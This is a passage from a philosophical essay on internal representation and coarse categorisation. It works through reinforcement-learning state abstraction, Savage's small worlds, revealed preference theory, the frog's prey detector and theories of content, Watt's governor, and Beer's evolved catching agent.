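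More awkwardly for the original model, people solved mazes faster when their awareness differed more from its predictions. The paper suggests that the mazes' layout may explain this, since people were quicker when the relevant obstacles lay on one side. Performance had little room to vary in any case, because participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and took routes close to the best one.

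A person who considers all seven obstacles and a person who considers three may take the same route. A single external description would then fit both, as with the two thermostats.

### What a coarse division preserves

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, state abstraction means grouping states to make a problem smaller. A canteen with a four-day menu shows what a grouping can keep and lose. A diner gets 2 points from a spicy lunch at the canteen, 0 from a mild one, and 1 from a sandwich elsewhere. Her choice doesn't affect the menu.

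| Today's dish | Tomorrow's dish | Best choice today | Best total over both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy meat | Spicy dairy | canteen | 4 |
| Spicy dairy | Mild meat | canteen | 3 |
| Mild meat | Mild dairy | sandwich | 2 |
| Mild dairy | Spicy meat | sandwich | 3 |

If the diner divides the four states into "spicy" and "mild", she can still make the best choice every day, but she can't predict whether tomorrow's lunch will be spicy or mild, because one spicy dish is followed by another spicy dish and the other by a mild one. Masha's division into "meat" and "dairy" lets the diner predict tomorrow's group, since the two always alternate. But it doesn't tell her which choice is best, because each group contains one dish worth 2 points and one worth nothing.

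*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives a condition under which the current group and the action are enough to predict the next group. For each action, all the states in a group must have the same probability of leading to each other group. Dividing the dishes into "meat or dairy" meets this condition, but dividing them into "spicy or mild" does not. The paper's algorithm splits groups only as far as the condition requires, and starting from "spicy or mild" it has to separate all four dishes.

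A division that preserves the best action also does so only for a particular task. Suppose the canteen keeps the same menu but starts to require orders a day in advance. The diner now needs a different division. She should order on spicy-meat and mild-dairy days, because a spicy dish comes next, and knowing only that today's dish is spicy no longer helps her.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five kinds of abstraction. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP in which the agent can observe the state.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each kind guarantees. The last column of the table concerns Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error.

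| States in a group share | Does planning with the groups find the best policy? | Does Q-learning find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards and chances of moving to each group | yes | yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | yes | yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | yes | yes |
| The best action and its value | yes | yes, though the estimates may never settle |
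| The best action only | not always | not always |

The diner's "spicy or mild" is of the last kind, because it groups spicy meat with spicy dairy although they are worth 4 and 3 points over two days. This does no harm while she can't influence the menu. But if she could choose whether to start on the spicy meat day or the spicy dairy day, and planned using only "spicy", she would treat them as equal and might pick the worse one.

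The other kinds of abstraction differ in how much irrelevant detail they have to keep. In a small test world from Walsh and colleagues, a colour affects only the value of an action that the best policy never takes. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action has to keep track of the colour, but one that preserves only the best action and its value can ignore it.

All five kinds require exact matches. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact abstraction has nothing to merge when no two situations are identical, so they study groupings of situations that are merely similar. Real lunches are surely closer to this case than to the canteen.

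### Small worlds and a rotten egg

Decision theorists met the same difficulty before reinforcement learning existed. The statistician Leonard Savage recognised in *The Foundations of Statistics* that nobody can plan with a complete description of the world. People plan within a "small world", which leaves out some of the distinctions in the larger one. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The small world has only two states, "good egg" and "rotten egg". Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and left it to judgement.

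A bad choice of states can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the egg is rotten with probability 0.2, a good omelette is worth 10 and a ruined one is worth 0. Breaking the egg into a saucer first guarantees a good omelette, but the extra washing-up reduces the value by 1. With the states "good egg" and "rotten egg", using the saucer is worth 9 and breaking the egg straight into the bowl is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the cook instead uses the states "good omelette" and "ruined omelette", she is better off without the washing-up in either state. So if she gives these states the same probabilities whatever she does, she will always choose the bowl. This is a mistake because her choice affects which state comes about, and Savage's theory needs states that do not depend on the act.

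Richard Jeffrey's decision theory gets the same answer with either set of states. It weights each state by its probability given the act:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) V(A and Sᵢ)

With the omelette states, the saucer is still worth 1 × 9 = 9 and the bowl is still worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The value of an act stays the same however the cook divides up the possibilities, a property called partition invariance. Aronowitz accepts that her argument does not apply to ideal agents, because it depends on limits to what an agent can compute.

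Despite partition invariance, the choice of partition can still do harm for everyone else. If the four canteen dishes are equally likely, eating at the canteen is worth 1 point on average, however the diner groups the dishes. Now suppose she has time to ask one question before she decides. If she asks whether today's dish is spicy, she can eat it when it is and have a sandwich otherwise, for an average of 1.5 points. If she asks whether it contains meat, the canteen is still worth 1 after either answer, no better than the sandwich. In a similar example from Aronowitz, a man called Hamza cares about birds and knows that a visible coating matters more to them than whether a window has one pane or two. He compares single-pane with double-pane windows anyway, and so buys a window that is worse by his own standards.

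### What a choice reveals

Economists who follow revealed preference theory treat a preference as a pattern in what someone chooses. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) supports this approach but accepts a "limited mentalism" about the options. To say what a person prefers, a theorist has to say what the options are, which requires appealing to the person's mental states.

Suppose a friend of Masha's chooses ice cream over fruit on Monday and fruit over ice cream on Tuesday. If the options are just two desserts, her preferences seem to have reversed. But if she still keeps the dietary law and had beef on Tuesday, ice cream that day meant dairy after meat, which was a different option for her. An observer can't tell what she prefers from her choices without deciding whether the two ice creams count as the same option.

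Aronowitz infers that behaviourist theories may be unable to account for open-ended choices. Thoma concedes less, holding that preferences themselves can still be behavioural. Critics think even this is too generous to behaviourism. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the recent philosophical defences of the theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, on a par with electrons.

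### Would a finer list do?

A behaviourist can reply that the observer's list of states was too coarse. If the list includes what the friend ate earlier, the two ice creams are different external states, and the apparent reversal disappears without any mention of how she sees her options. Likewise, if the list covers enough of Masha's surroundings and past, the composition argument from the robot case gives a rule that predicts each of her lunches.

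This seems right as a claim about prediction, but the rule might be of little use to anyone trying to understand Masha. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a meal produce more than a million situations. If the rule is a table, it has separate lines for a cheese omelette, a yoghurt soup and a bowl of ice cream, and nothing in it explains why these belong together. Someone who knows the question Masha asks herself can trace the grouping to a law she no longer believes in. He can also guess how she would classify a dish that isn't on the list, and what might change if she stopped asking.

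Grouping the situations in which Masha makes the same choice is an unreliable way for the behaviourist to recover her partition from the table, because people can make the same choices for different reasons. If every spicy dish in the canteen is red and every mild dish is pale, a diner who looks for spice and a diner who looks for red food will choose identically until the cook makes a mild tomato stew. The behaviourist could then add the stew to the list, along with any other situation that would separate the two diners. The behaviourist could also count what people say as behaviour, because Ho and colleagues had only ratings, answers and mouse movements as evidence.

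By this stage the two sides would accept much the same evidence but still disagree about whether a partition only summarises what a person would do or is a state of the person that helps to produce that behaviour. Aronowitz finds the second reading more straightforward but does not claim to have ruled out a behaviourist account.

One result from the mazes gives the second reading some support. Ho and colleagues also asked people about the obstacles after they had planned a route but before they had moved, and the model predicted their awareness then too. So people's awareness of relevant and irrelevant obstacles already differed before they moved. An explanation of how people found their routes probably has to include that difference, although a rule that maps mazes to routes can leave it out.

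## The frog's prey detector: what a coarse signal is about

Physiologists can record the signals a frog's eye sends to its brain, even though the frog can't report how it divides up the world. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) made such recordings in leopard frogs for *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. On land, a frog hunts by sight. It will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat, but it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move.

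Each frog lay motionless on a cork platform with a grey metal hemisphere in front of its eye. The researchers used magnets to move small objects around on the hemisphere's inner surface while an electrode recorded from fibres running from the eye to the brain. Most fibres fell into four groups, which responded to sharp edges, small convex dark shapes, moving edges and dimming. The second group, the "convexity detectors", became famous. Each fibre in this group responds to a small patch of the visual field, about 7° wide in the researchers' example.

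| What happens in the patch | Response of the fibre |
|---|---|
| A dark object up to 3° wide moves through | fires until the object leaves |
| The object enters and stops | keeps firing |
| The lights then go out for a tenth of a second | stops, and stays silent when they return |
| A dark 8° square enters edge first | none |
| The same square enters corner first | strong |
| An object lighter than its background moves through | almost none |
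| A colour photograph of grass and flowers moves | none |
| A fly-sized object moves across the photograph | strong |
| The same object moves together with the photograph | none |

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also noticed that the fibres have a kind of memory, which a moment of darkness erases. A fibre may be firing while a motionless disc is in view, or it may be silent with the same disc in view because the lights have just flickered. As with the robot at the junction, the present scene alone does not determine the internal state.

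These frogs were not free to hunt, so the experiment did not connect the fibres with snapping. Jörg-Peter Ewert's work on common toads, which began in the 1960s, came closer. He counted how often toads turned towards or avoided moving dummies. A stripe moving along its own length, like a worm, set off prey-catching much more readily than the same stripe turned at right angles to its path, so the toad's response depends on how the shape is oriented relative to its movement.

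Ewert found cells with a matching preference in the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain. These cells, called T5(2), fired strongly for the worm-like stripe and weakly for the other, whichever way the stripe moved. He proposed that some cells excite them and that cells in a neighbouring region inhibit them. Wang and Arbib, who modelled the toad's visual system, describe a T5(2) cell's firing as signalling the presence of a worm-like stimulus.

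### One signal, several causes

Philosophers usually simplify this anatomy to a single internal signal, S, that makes the frog snap. Flies, pellets and moving dots can all produce S, so it is too coarse to distinguish them, and we can ask which of its causes it is about. The table shows whether S would be true or false under four possible answers. The crow in the table is 50 cm long and 30 m away, so it spans just under 1° of the frog's view.

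| Cause of S | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" | "A certain pattern on the retina" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | true | true | true | true |
| Edible beetle | false | true | true | true |
| Pellet on a thread | false | false | true | true |
| Distant crow | false | false | false | true |
| Electrode in the brain | false | false | false | false |

We can't tell from the frog's behaviour alone which column is right. Most theories meant to settle the question appeal to biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they usually define a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it. A heart thumps as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so only pumping is its function. A heart that can't pump still has this function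 but fails to perform it. Proponents of these theories try to explain false representation as a similar kind of failure.

### Indicators and dependence

The philosopher Fred Dretske starts from a strict notion of indication. A signal indicates a condition if, given the signal and suitable background circumstances, the probability of the condition is 1. Suppose that flies cause 95 of every 100 signals in a pond and drifting seeds cause the other 5. The probability of a fly given the signal is then 0.95, so the signal indicates only "fly or seed", not "fly".

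Indication can never be wrong, and neither can representation on the toy theory that a state represents whatever causes it. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, describes how Dretske uses function to allow for error. On Dretske's account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it may fail to perform that function.

Dretske himself found a difficulty with this. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water with little oxygen, and a bar magnet can lure them up to their deaths. The magnets misrepresent in this case if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. S has the same problem, since the frog detects flies through a pattern of light. Dretske's first solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is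 no fixed list of patterns that its signal could be about instead.

A frog with one innate way of detecting prey fails this test. On this version of the theory, its signal has no determinate content, so snapping at a pellet is not definitely an error. The main objection is that the requirement denies content to innate sensory systems in general. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a condition for having content and kept it only for content that explains behaviour. This answers the objection but leaves open what an innate detector's signal is about.

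Jerry Fodor tried to avoid appealing to functions. He proposed that things trigger a thought mistakenly only because other things trigger it correctly, and not the other way round, which he called asymmetric dependence. Crumpled paper blowing down a street may make someone think "cat", but only because cats trigger that thought. If cats stopped triggering it, the paper would too, but cats would still trigger it if the paper stopped.

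His test favours "small, dark, moving thing" as the content of the frog's signal S. If such things no longer triggered S, flies wouldn't trigger it either. But if flies evolved to be large and pale and so stopped triggering S, pellets would still trigger it. On this account, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no error.

But the same test also suggests that S is about the pattern on the frog's retina, because if that pattern no longer triggered S, nothing outside the frog would. Fodor replies that a thought such as "cat" does not depend on any particular pattern, because we can see a cat from many angles, hear it or infer that it is there. This reply helps much less with a frog, which depends on a narrow range of patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Fodor's theory refers to an "intact" perceiver, so it may need a notion of proper function after all.

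### What feeds the frog and what its eye responds to

Fodor also argued that functions can't settle what S is about. If the flies in a pond are the only small, dark, moving things there, then a tendency to snap at flies is as useful as a tendency to snap at small, dark, moving things. The standard reply is that natural selection favours a trait for particular effects, as it favoured the heart for pumping blood. But both descriptions of the frog pick out something that mattered to selection, because its ancestors fed on flies by detecting small, dark, moving things. A theory has to specify which part of this causal process fixes the content, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander choose different parts.

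Millikan finds a signal's content by looking at the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. One consumer of S is the frog's prey-catching system, so we ask what had to be true of the world when S helped that system do what it was selected for. Ancestral frogs got a meal only when there was food where they snapped, so S means roughly "frog food there". Snapping at a pellet is therefore an error, even if the frog's eye is working perfectly. S doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough for snapping to benefit ancestral frogs.

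Critics worry that this makes the content too specific. A frog didn't benefit from a fly that carried a deadly infection, or from one it caught beside a hungry crow, so S might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan can exclude constant background conditions such as gravity, because S does not normally vary with them. She also appeals to the least detailed explanation of the consumer's past success.

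In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga thinks that this only partly works. His example is a group of neurons that helps dragonflies catch prey, which they do in about 95% of attempts. Looking at the consumer rules out light on the retina as the content, but it leaves several candidates, because being nutritious, small and free of poison all help explain why catching the prey was useful. One could say that the signal represents all of these properties at once, but Artiga points out that no scientist attributes that content to it.

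Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation lets some of them detect red. They enjoy the sight, so they climb a hill every morning to see more of it. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces means something like "fewer snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would join a crowd of them around a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She replies that if animals could represent only the properties that affect their senses, a tortoise could never represent something as food, because nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

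Neander asks what the frog's visual system was selected to respond to. A system can be selected for responding to something only if it did respond to it, which rules out nutritional value because no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to it. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier gives Neander's 2017 formula: a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. By this formula, the frog's state S has the content "small, dark, moving thing" or something close to it. The pattern on the retina also causes S, but Neander excludes it from the content because the eye responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the object.

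On this theory, S is not in error when a pellet causes it, which seems to leave out the kind of mistake that matters most to a frog. Neander replies that there are other errors. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. S then occurs in response to something it was not selected to respond to. A healthy frog's response to the distant crow might also be an error, if "small" refers to the size of the object and not the size of its image.

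The encyclopedia entry, which Neander co-wrote, defends her choice as the right one for explaining how vision works. The experiments give this some support, because Lettvin and colleagues could describe what made the fibres fire without mentioning nutrition. But that description leaves out why frogs that responded this way did well, which Millikan's theory is better suited to explaining.

Nicholas Shea's more recent theory begins with what he calls task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces across a range of circumstances and tends to produce because they were useful in the past. The benefit may have come through evolution, learning, or helping the individual animal survive. For a frog, one such outcome is catching food at different positions. On this theory, the content of S is the condition whose correlation with S most directly explains how the frog achieves this.

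The signal's correlation with small, dark, moving things helps to explain the frog's success only because many of those things are food. Its correlation with food explains that success more directly, so Shea's theory favours the content "food there" and counts a signal triggered by a pellet as an error. It is less clear how the theory would choose between "food", "fly" and "nutritious thing". Artiga mentions Shea's theory among many proposed solutions to the indeterminacy problem and says the consensus seems to be that none is convincing.

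One possible reply is to accept some indeterminacy in simple animals. David Papineau takes this view of creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires, and Daniel Dennett also sees no problem with it. It seems reasonable for frogs, since perhaps nothing in a frog's life depends on the difference between "fly" and "food". Artiga worries that the same reasoning would imply that many unconscious states in human brains are indeterminate too.

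### Does the detector represent anything?

All these theories assume that S has content. William Ramsey questions this with his job description challenge. To call a state a representation, we should be able to show that it functions as one inside the system. A detector seems to be only a link in a causal chain, in which the fly causes S and S causes the snap. A part of a steam governor, the next case, can also be a link in a causal chain.

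Dretske gave a partial answer by distinguishing the cause that triggers a movement from the cause that explains why the system is wired as it is. What S indicates may explain why S is connected to the frog's tongue and not to its legs, even though it does not trigger the tongue's movement. But he thought that what a state indicates explains an animal's behaviour in this way only when the animal has learned the connection, not when it has inherited it.

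Rupert develops this answer into three conditions for a *mental* representation. The state must belong to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour. It must help to guide behaviour towards the things it is supposed to represent. Its role must also depend on distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning by correcting errors. Many detectors in animals that learn could count as mental representations under these conditions, but a fixed link between S and the snap would probably fail the third.

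Other philosophers concede that mere detectors don't represent and look for something more like a map. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, warns that a loose definition of a map would also include detectors. For example, a cell in a cricket's ear that is "on" for bat calls and "off" otherwise has two states that correspond to two external conditions, and the cricket uses them to escape. A stricter definition requires the animal to use the *relations* between its internal states, as someone planning a trip uses the distances between dots on a map.

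Lettvin and colleagues found that the four groups of fibres end in four layers of the frog's tectum, each laid out as a map of the retina. If each point on a map simply has its own connection to a movement, the map only helps the frog aim. The frog then uses the individual points but not the relations between them, so the stricter definition still excludes it.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the idea that tracking something is enough to represent it. They argue that one thing can vary reliably with another without having content that could be true or false, and that natural selection does not add such content. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) quotes them on chasing and grasping a swirling leaf, which Hutto and Myin say is directed at the leaf without representing it. On this view, a frog that aims at flies can miss its proper target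 by snapping at a pellet without anything in its brain being false.

Rupert thinks that part of their case begs the question. They assert that "bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world", but Dretske defined indication mathematically. If the relation he defined helps to explain behaviour, it hardly matters that it differs from our everyday notion. Defenders of function-based theories add that S is correct under a certain condition, such as when food is present. They deny that S must also distinguish "fly" from "frog food" as finely as language does.

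Rusanen and colleagues offer a different reply, based on reinforcement learning. A system that plans its actions can use internal states to represent the rewards it expects, and these states need not describe the outside world. Yet they allow that a small, simple creature with few possible actions, such as a fly, may get by without representations, and the same might well be true of the frog.

Frances Egan keeps the language of content but gives it a smaller role. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, an online discussion of these theories, she says that no existing naturalistic account picks out content as fine-grained and determinate as we assume it to be. In her view, a scientific theory describes the mechanism and the function it computes, while talk of flies or food is an explanatory gloss that connects the mechanism to the behaviour we want to understand.

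The right gloss depends on the question. A physiologist studying the retina might say that S represents a small, dark, moving thing, while an ecologist studying how frogs feed might say that it represents food. Responding to the pellet is an error on the ecologist's gloss but not on the physiologist's. One might object that content then depends on the scientist's interests and so cannot explain the frog's behavior. Egan can reply that the mechanism causes the behavior, and that facts about the frog and its surroundings still make some glosses much more useful than others.

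In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond defends a related view. An engineer who thinks of voltages as 1s and 0s can use logic to understand a circuit. Richmond suggests that neuroscientists similarly talk of representation to apply the structure of one domain to another, and that we can explain why this works without first defining representation. Such talk could help us find real structure in the frog's brain even if it doesn't settle whether S is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

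### Why the snap is not yet a mistake

A simple external description of the frog might be "snap when a small, dark, moving thing comes within reach". This fits flies and pellets equally well, and it would stay the same whether S meant "food", meant "small, dark, moving thing", or had no content at all. It covers the frog's snap at a pellet but contains nothing that could make that snap a mistake.

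If functions depend on history, looking inside the frog would not settle what its signals are about either. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an atom-for-atom copy of himself that forms by chance. A frog copied in the same way would have the same fibres and snap at the same pellets as an ordinary frog, but it would have no ancestors, so on Millikan's and Neander's theories its signals would have no content and could not be false. Many people find this hard to accept in the case of Swampman, who would seem to talk and think like Davidson. Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide here, just as a liquid's look and taste do not settle whether it is water.

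Adding the frog's evolutionary history to the external description would supply the facts that, on these theories, determine what the frog's signal represents, but it would not improve predictions about the next snap. Someone interested only in prediction can therefore ignore whether the frog has made a mistake.

Repetition alone could make a toad stop responding to something it mistook for prey, without the toad ever comparing its signal with what it found. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, may stop toads from approaching wind-blown leaves again and again. In experiments they describe, toads that had stopped responding to one worm-like pattern would sometimes respond to another, depending on which pattern came first. So a toad can tell apart patterns that it would initially treat as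 prey, but its change in response doesn't by itself show that it detected an error.

A false belief is easier to separate from a failed action in the umbrella example than in the simplified frog. If the day stays dry, the woman's belief was false, and she might learn this by looking at the sky, without ever opening the umbrella. In the frog, S only makes the animal snap. A defender of content can say that S was false and so led to a wasted snap, while Hutto and Myin can say that the snap was wasted without calling S false.

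## The steam governor and an evolved catching agent: control by coupling

The frog's signal travels in one direction, from the eye to the tongue. In a steam engine with a governor, the engine's speed moves the governor, which in turn alters the engine's speed. Timothy van Gelder proposed the governor as a model of cognition and argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that it controls the engine without representing anything.

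James Watt wanted an engine's flywheel to turn at a steady speed even when the fire burned unevenly or the load changed. He borrowed a device from windmills. A vertical spindle turns at a speed proportional to the flywheel's, and two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from it. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing, and a linkage gradually closes the steam valve as they rise.

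Suppose a mill disconnects one of its machines. The engine has less to drive, so it speeds up. The arms then rise and narrow the valve, less steam reaches the engine, and it slows down again. It settles slightly above its old speed, because a lighter load needs less steam. The valve has to stay a little narrower than before, and the arms stay high enough to keep it there only if the spindle turns slightly faster.

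Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary "computational governor". Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, quotes his design, which amounts to the following loop:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed.
2. If the two match, start again.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
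4. Move the valve and start again.

This device needs numbers that stand for the actual speed, the desired speed and the pressure. Van Gelder calls it "homuncular", meaning that each part does one task, like a little worker. He thinks devices built this way usually also compute, use representations and operate in a repeating sequence. On his account, Watt's governor does none of this. No part of it stores the desired speed, and no measuring step has to finish before the valve moves.

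### Where the arms settle

Van Gelder gives an equation for the arms. Let θ be their angle from the vertical, ω the speed of the engine, and nω the speed of the spindle, where n is the gear ratio. Then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the inward pull of gravity (g) on arms of length l, and the third is friction at the hinges, with strength set by r.

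To find where the arms settle, we hold the spindle speed fixed and set the velocity and acceleration of the angle to zero. The friction term disappears, and for arms that are off the vertical the rest reduces to

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

If the arms are 0.5 m long, g/l is 9.81/0.5 = 19.62.

| Spindle speed (radians per second) | cos θ | Settled angle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | no solution, since 19.62/16 is more than 1 | 0° |
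| 5 | 19.62/25 = 0.785 | 38° |
| 6 | 19.62/36 = 0.545 | 57° |
| 7 | 19.62/49 = 0.400 | 66° |

Below about 4.4 radians per second the arms hang straight down, so their angle is the same at all slow speeds. Above that, each speed has its own settled angle, so someone who saw the arms settled at 57° could work out how fast the spindle was turning.

The arm angle doesn't match the spindle speed while the speed is changing. If the spindle suddenly goes from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms are still at 38°. They accelerate outwards, may swing past 57°, and settle at 57° only because of friction. Without friction, small swings around that angle would repeat about every 1.25 seconds indefinitely. So at 6 radians per second the arms can be at many different angles, and the valve can therefore have many different openings.

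The position and motion of the governor's arms depend on what the engine was doing a moment ago. So, by the condition from the robot at the junction, no function of the engine's present speed can reproduce what the governor does. An external description has to include the recent history of the speed or count the arms as part of the surroundings. The governor therefore has something like the robot's memory, even though it stores no symbols.

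The calculation so far treats the engine's speed as given, as if the arms were detached from the valve. When they are connected, the speed depends on the valve, and therefore on the arms. Van Gelder describes this dependence with a second equation, which he gives only in outline. Two systems are *coupled* when the variables of each affect how the other changes, as with the engine and the governor.

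### Does the angle stand in for the speed?

Van Gelder accepts the usual definition of a representation as a stand-in that guides behaviour. He gives four reasons not to say that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, though he admits that it is tempting to say so. Bechtel disputes each reason.

Van Gelder first argues that describing a system in representational terms should help to explain it, yet standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that an explanation can describe one state standing in for another without using the word "representation", and he thinks these explanations do. The engine runs on steam pressure, the arms rise through centrifugal force, and the valve moves through a mechanical linkage. A flywheel's speed can't turn a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that could move the valve. Someone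 who didn't understand the governor would need to learn this first.

Van Gelder also points out that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but says that the governor also has what else representation requires, a part that uses the angle because of what it indicates. Watt's design gives the arms the function of indicating speed, much as natural selection is supposed to give the frog's detector its function.

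Van Gelder's third argument is based on the lag. Except at equilibrium, the arm angle is always behind the spindle speed, and the valve is already responding to that angle, so he calls talk of a correlation "grossly inadequate". Bechtel considers this at most misrepresentation. Just after the spindle speed jumps from 5 to 6, the arms are still at the angle for 5. Theories of representation have to allow for error anyway, and most people accept that a representation may lag behind its cause.

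Bechtel's argument seems stronger here. The lag doesn't help the governor, since arms that followed the speed instantly would steady the engine at least as well and would not overshoot. The governor works because the angle of its arms closely tracks the speed. Lag would be a more serious problem for Bechtel in a system that *needed* its internal state not to match the current state of the world.

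In the argument he considers deepest, his last, Van Gelder says that the arm angle and the engine speed continuously determine each other, and he thinks "standing for" is too simple a relation to capture this. In *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, Clark (1998) compares this mutual influence to ballroom dancing, where each partner's movements continuously shape the other's. Van Gelder concludes that a system's inner workings can be "so subtle and complex as to defy description in representational terms".

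Bechtel answers that one thing can stand in for another while helping to change it. A speedometer still shows the car's speed when the driver uses it to adjust that speed. Mutual influence makes it harder to say what caused what, but it doesn't obviously prevent one part of the loop from carrying information for another.

Even if Bechtel is right, the angle represents very little. It can't be used to think about speed when the engine is off, and it has only one effect. Clark distinguishes "action-neutral" representations, which leave open what to do, from "action-oriented" ones, which have the response built in. If the governor has a representation at all, it is an extreme example of an action-oriented one. Ramsey's challenge to the frog's detector applies to the arms too. Chemero raised a related doubt about Bechtel's account by asking what talk of representation adds once we have the equations.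 It explains why the arms are there, which matters to an engineer who wants to replace them, but it doesn't help predict where they will be in two seconds.

Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks that critics of representation rely too much on intuitions about simple devices like the governor. Van Gelder used the governor as an example of a different kind of explanation and didn't claim that it thinks. Whether that kind of explanation works for cognition depends on more complicated cases.

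### The dynamical approach

*The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) turns the general claim into a slogan, "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", and defends it as an open empirical hypothesis. A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes over time. Researchers who take this approach write down such rules, often as differential equations, and study the paths the system can follow. They look for *attractors*, states or patterns that the system moves towards from a range of starting points. At a steady spindle speed of 6, the 57° angle is an attractor for the governor's arms.

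The computer scientist Randall Beer wanted a case that was more like perception but simple enough to analyse completely. His paper *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* describes a simulated agent that moves left and right along the ground while objects fall towards it. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds.

The agent has a round body 30 units across and looks upwards along seven rays, which fan out over 30°. When an object crosses a ray, that ray's sensor receives an input that grows as the object gets closer. Circles are 30 units wide and diamonds about 42. Each object starts up to 50 units to one side of the agent.

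Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to themselves and to each other as well as to two motor neurons. The difference between the outputs of the two motor neurons sets the agent's velocity. Each neuron's state s follows an equation of the form

τ ds/dt = −s + (weighted inputs)

If the inputs stay constant, s moves towards their total and covers about 63% of the distance in time τ. The neurons therefore lag behind what the sensors detect, as the governor's arms lag behind the engine.

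Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the strengths of the connections and the neurons' other parameters. The algorithm varied these values and kept the variants that scored better over 24 trials. An agent scored well by finishing close to the circles and far from the diamonds. Seven of the 14 evolutionary runs produced an average score above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials after 80 generations, and 97.08% on 10,000 new trials with random starting positions.

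This agent first moves to bring any object into the centre of its view, then sweeps back and forth underneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent is centred. If it is a diamond, the agent moves away. The sweeping probably helps because the agent's seven rays give such a coarse picture that the two shapes look much alike until the object has fallen most of the way.

Further tests showed that the agent relies mainly on width. It avoids an object with a corner on either side, but a corner pointing at it makes little difference. Beer also swapped one shape for the other partway through the fall to find out when the agent decided. Its commitment came and went several times and became stable only when it had nearly finished catching or avoiding the object.

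### What the analysis explained

The complete system has 16 variables, one for each neuron and two for the object's position relative to the agent. To make sense of it, Beer took each point in the agent's view and calculated the velocity at which the agent would settle if the object were frozen there. This gave him a map for each shape. In some regions the agent would move to centre the object, in others it would move away, and in one region in the middle of its view it would come to rest.

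The agent's motion never quite matches the map because the object keeps moving and the neurons take time to respond. As the agent centres an object, it overshoots, enters a region that turns it back, and overshoots again, which produces the sweeping. With a circle, the agent usually loses momentum in the region of rest on its last sweep and stays underneath. A diamond is wider, so the regions of avoidance are larger and push the agent away before it can stop.

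Beer used this account to make predictions. If width works by enlarging these regions, some diamonds much wider than any the agent met during evolution should lead it into the region of rest, so that it catches them. The agent did catch diamonds about 48 to 54 units wide, and those about 59 units or wider. Beer also predicted that the agent would avoid circles if the connection from one interneuron to another was briefly cut during the last sweep, and it did.

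Unlike the governor, this agent depends on its lag. When Beer shortened the interneurons' response times, so that their states followed the sensors more closely, performance dropped sharply. We therefore can't explain this agent's success by saying that its neurons track the object as well as they can, which makes van Gelder's point about lag stronger here than it was for the steam engine. The neurons could still represent something else, such as how the view has changed over the last few moments.

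Beer looked for representations in the network and reports finding no circle detector, no corner detector, and no combination of interneuron activity that stood in for width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. Their responses were also hard to interpret without considering the object's fall. When he held objects still at a distance of 75 units, the agent centred a circle and avoided a diamond, but at 50 units it did the opposite. In his view, the distinction between the shapes emerges only from the interaction of the network, the body and the falling object.

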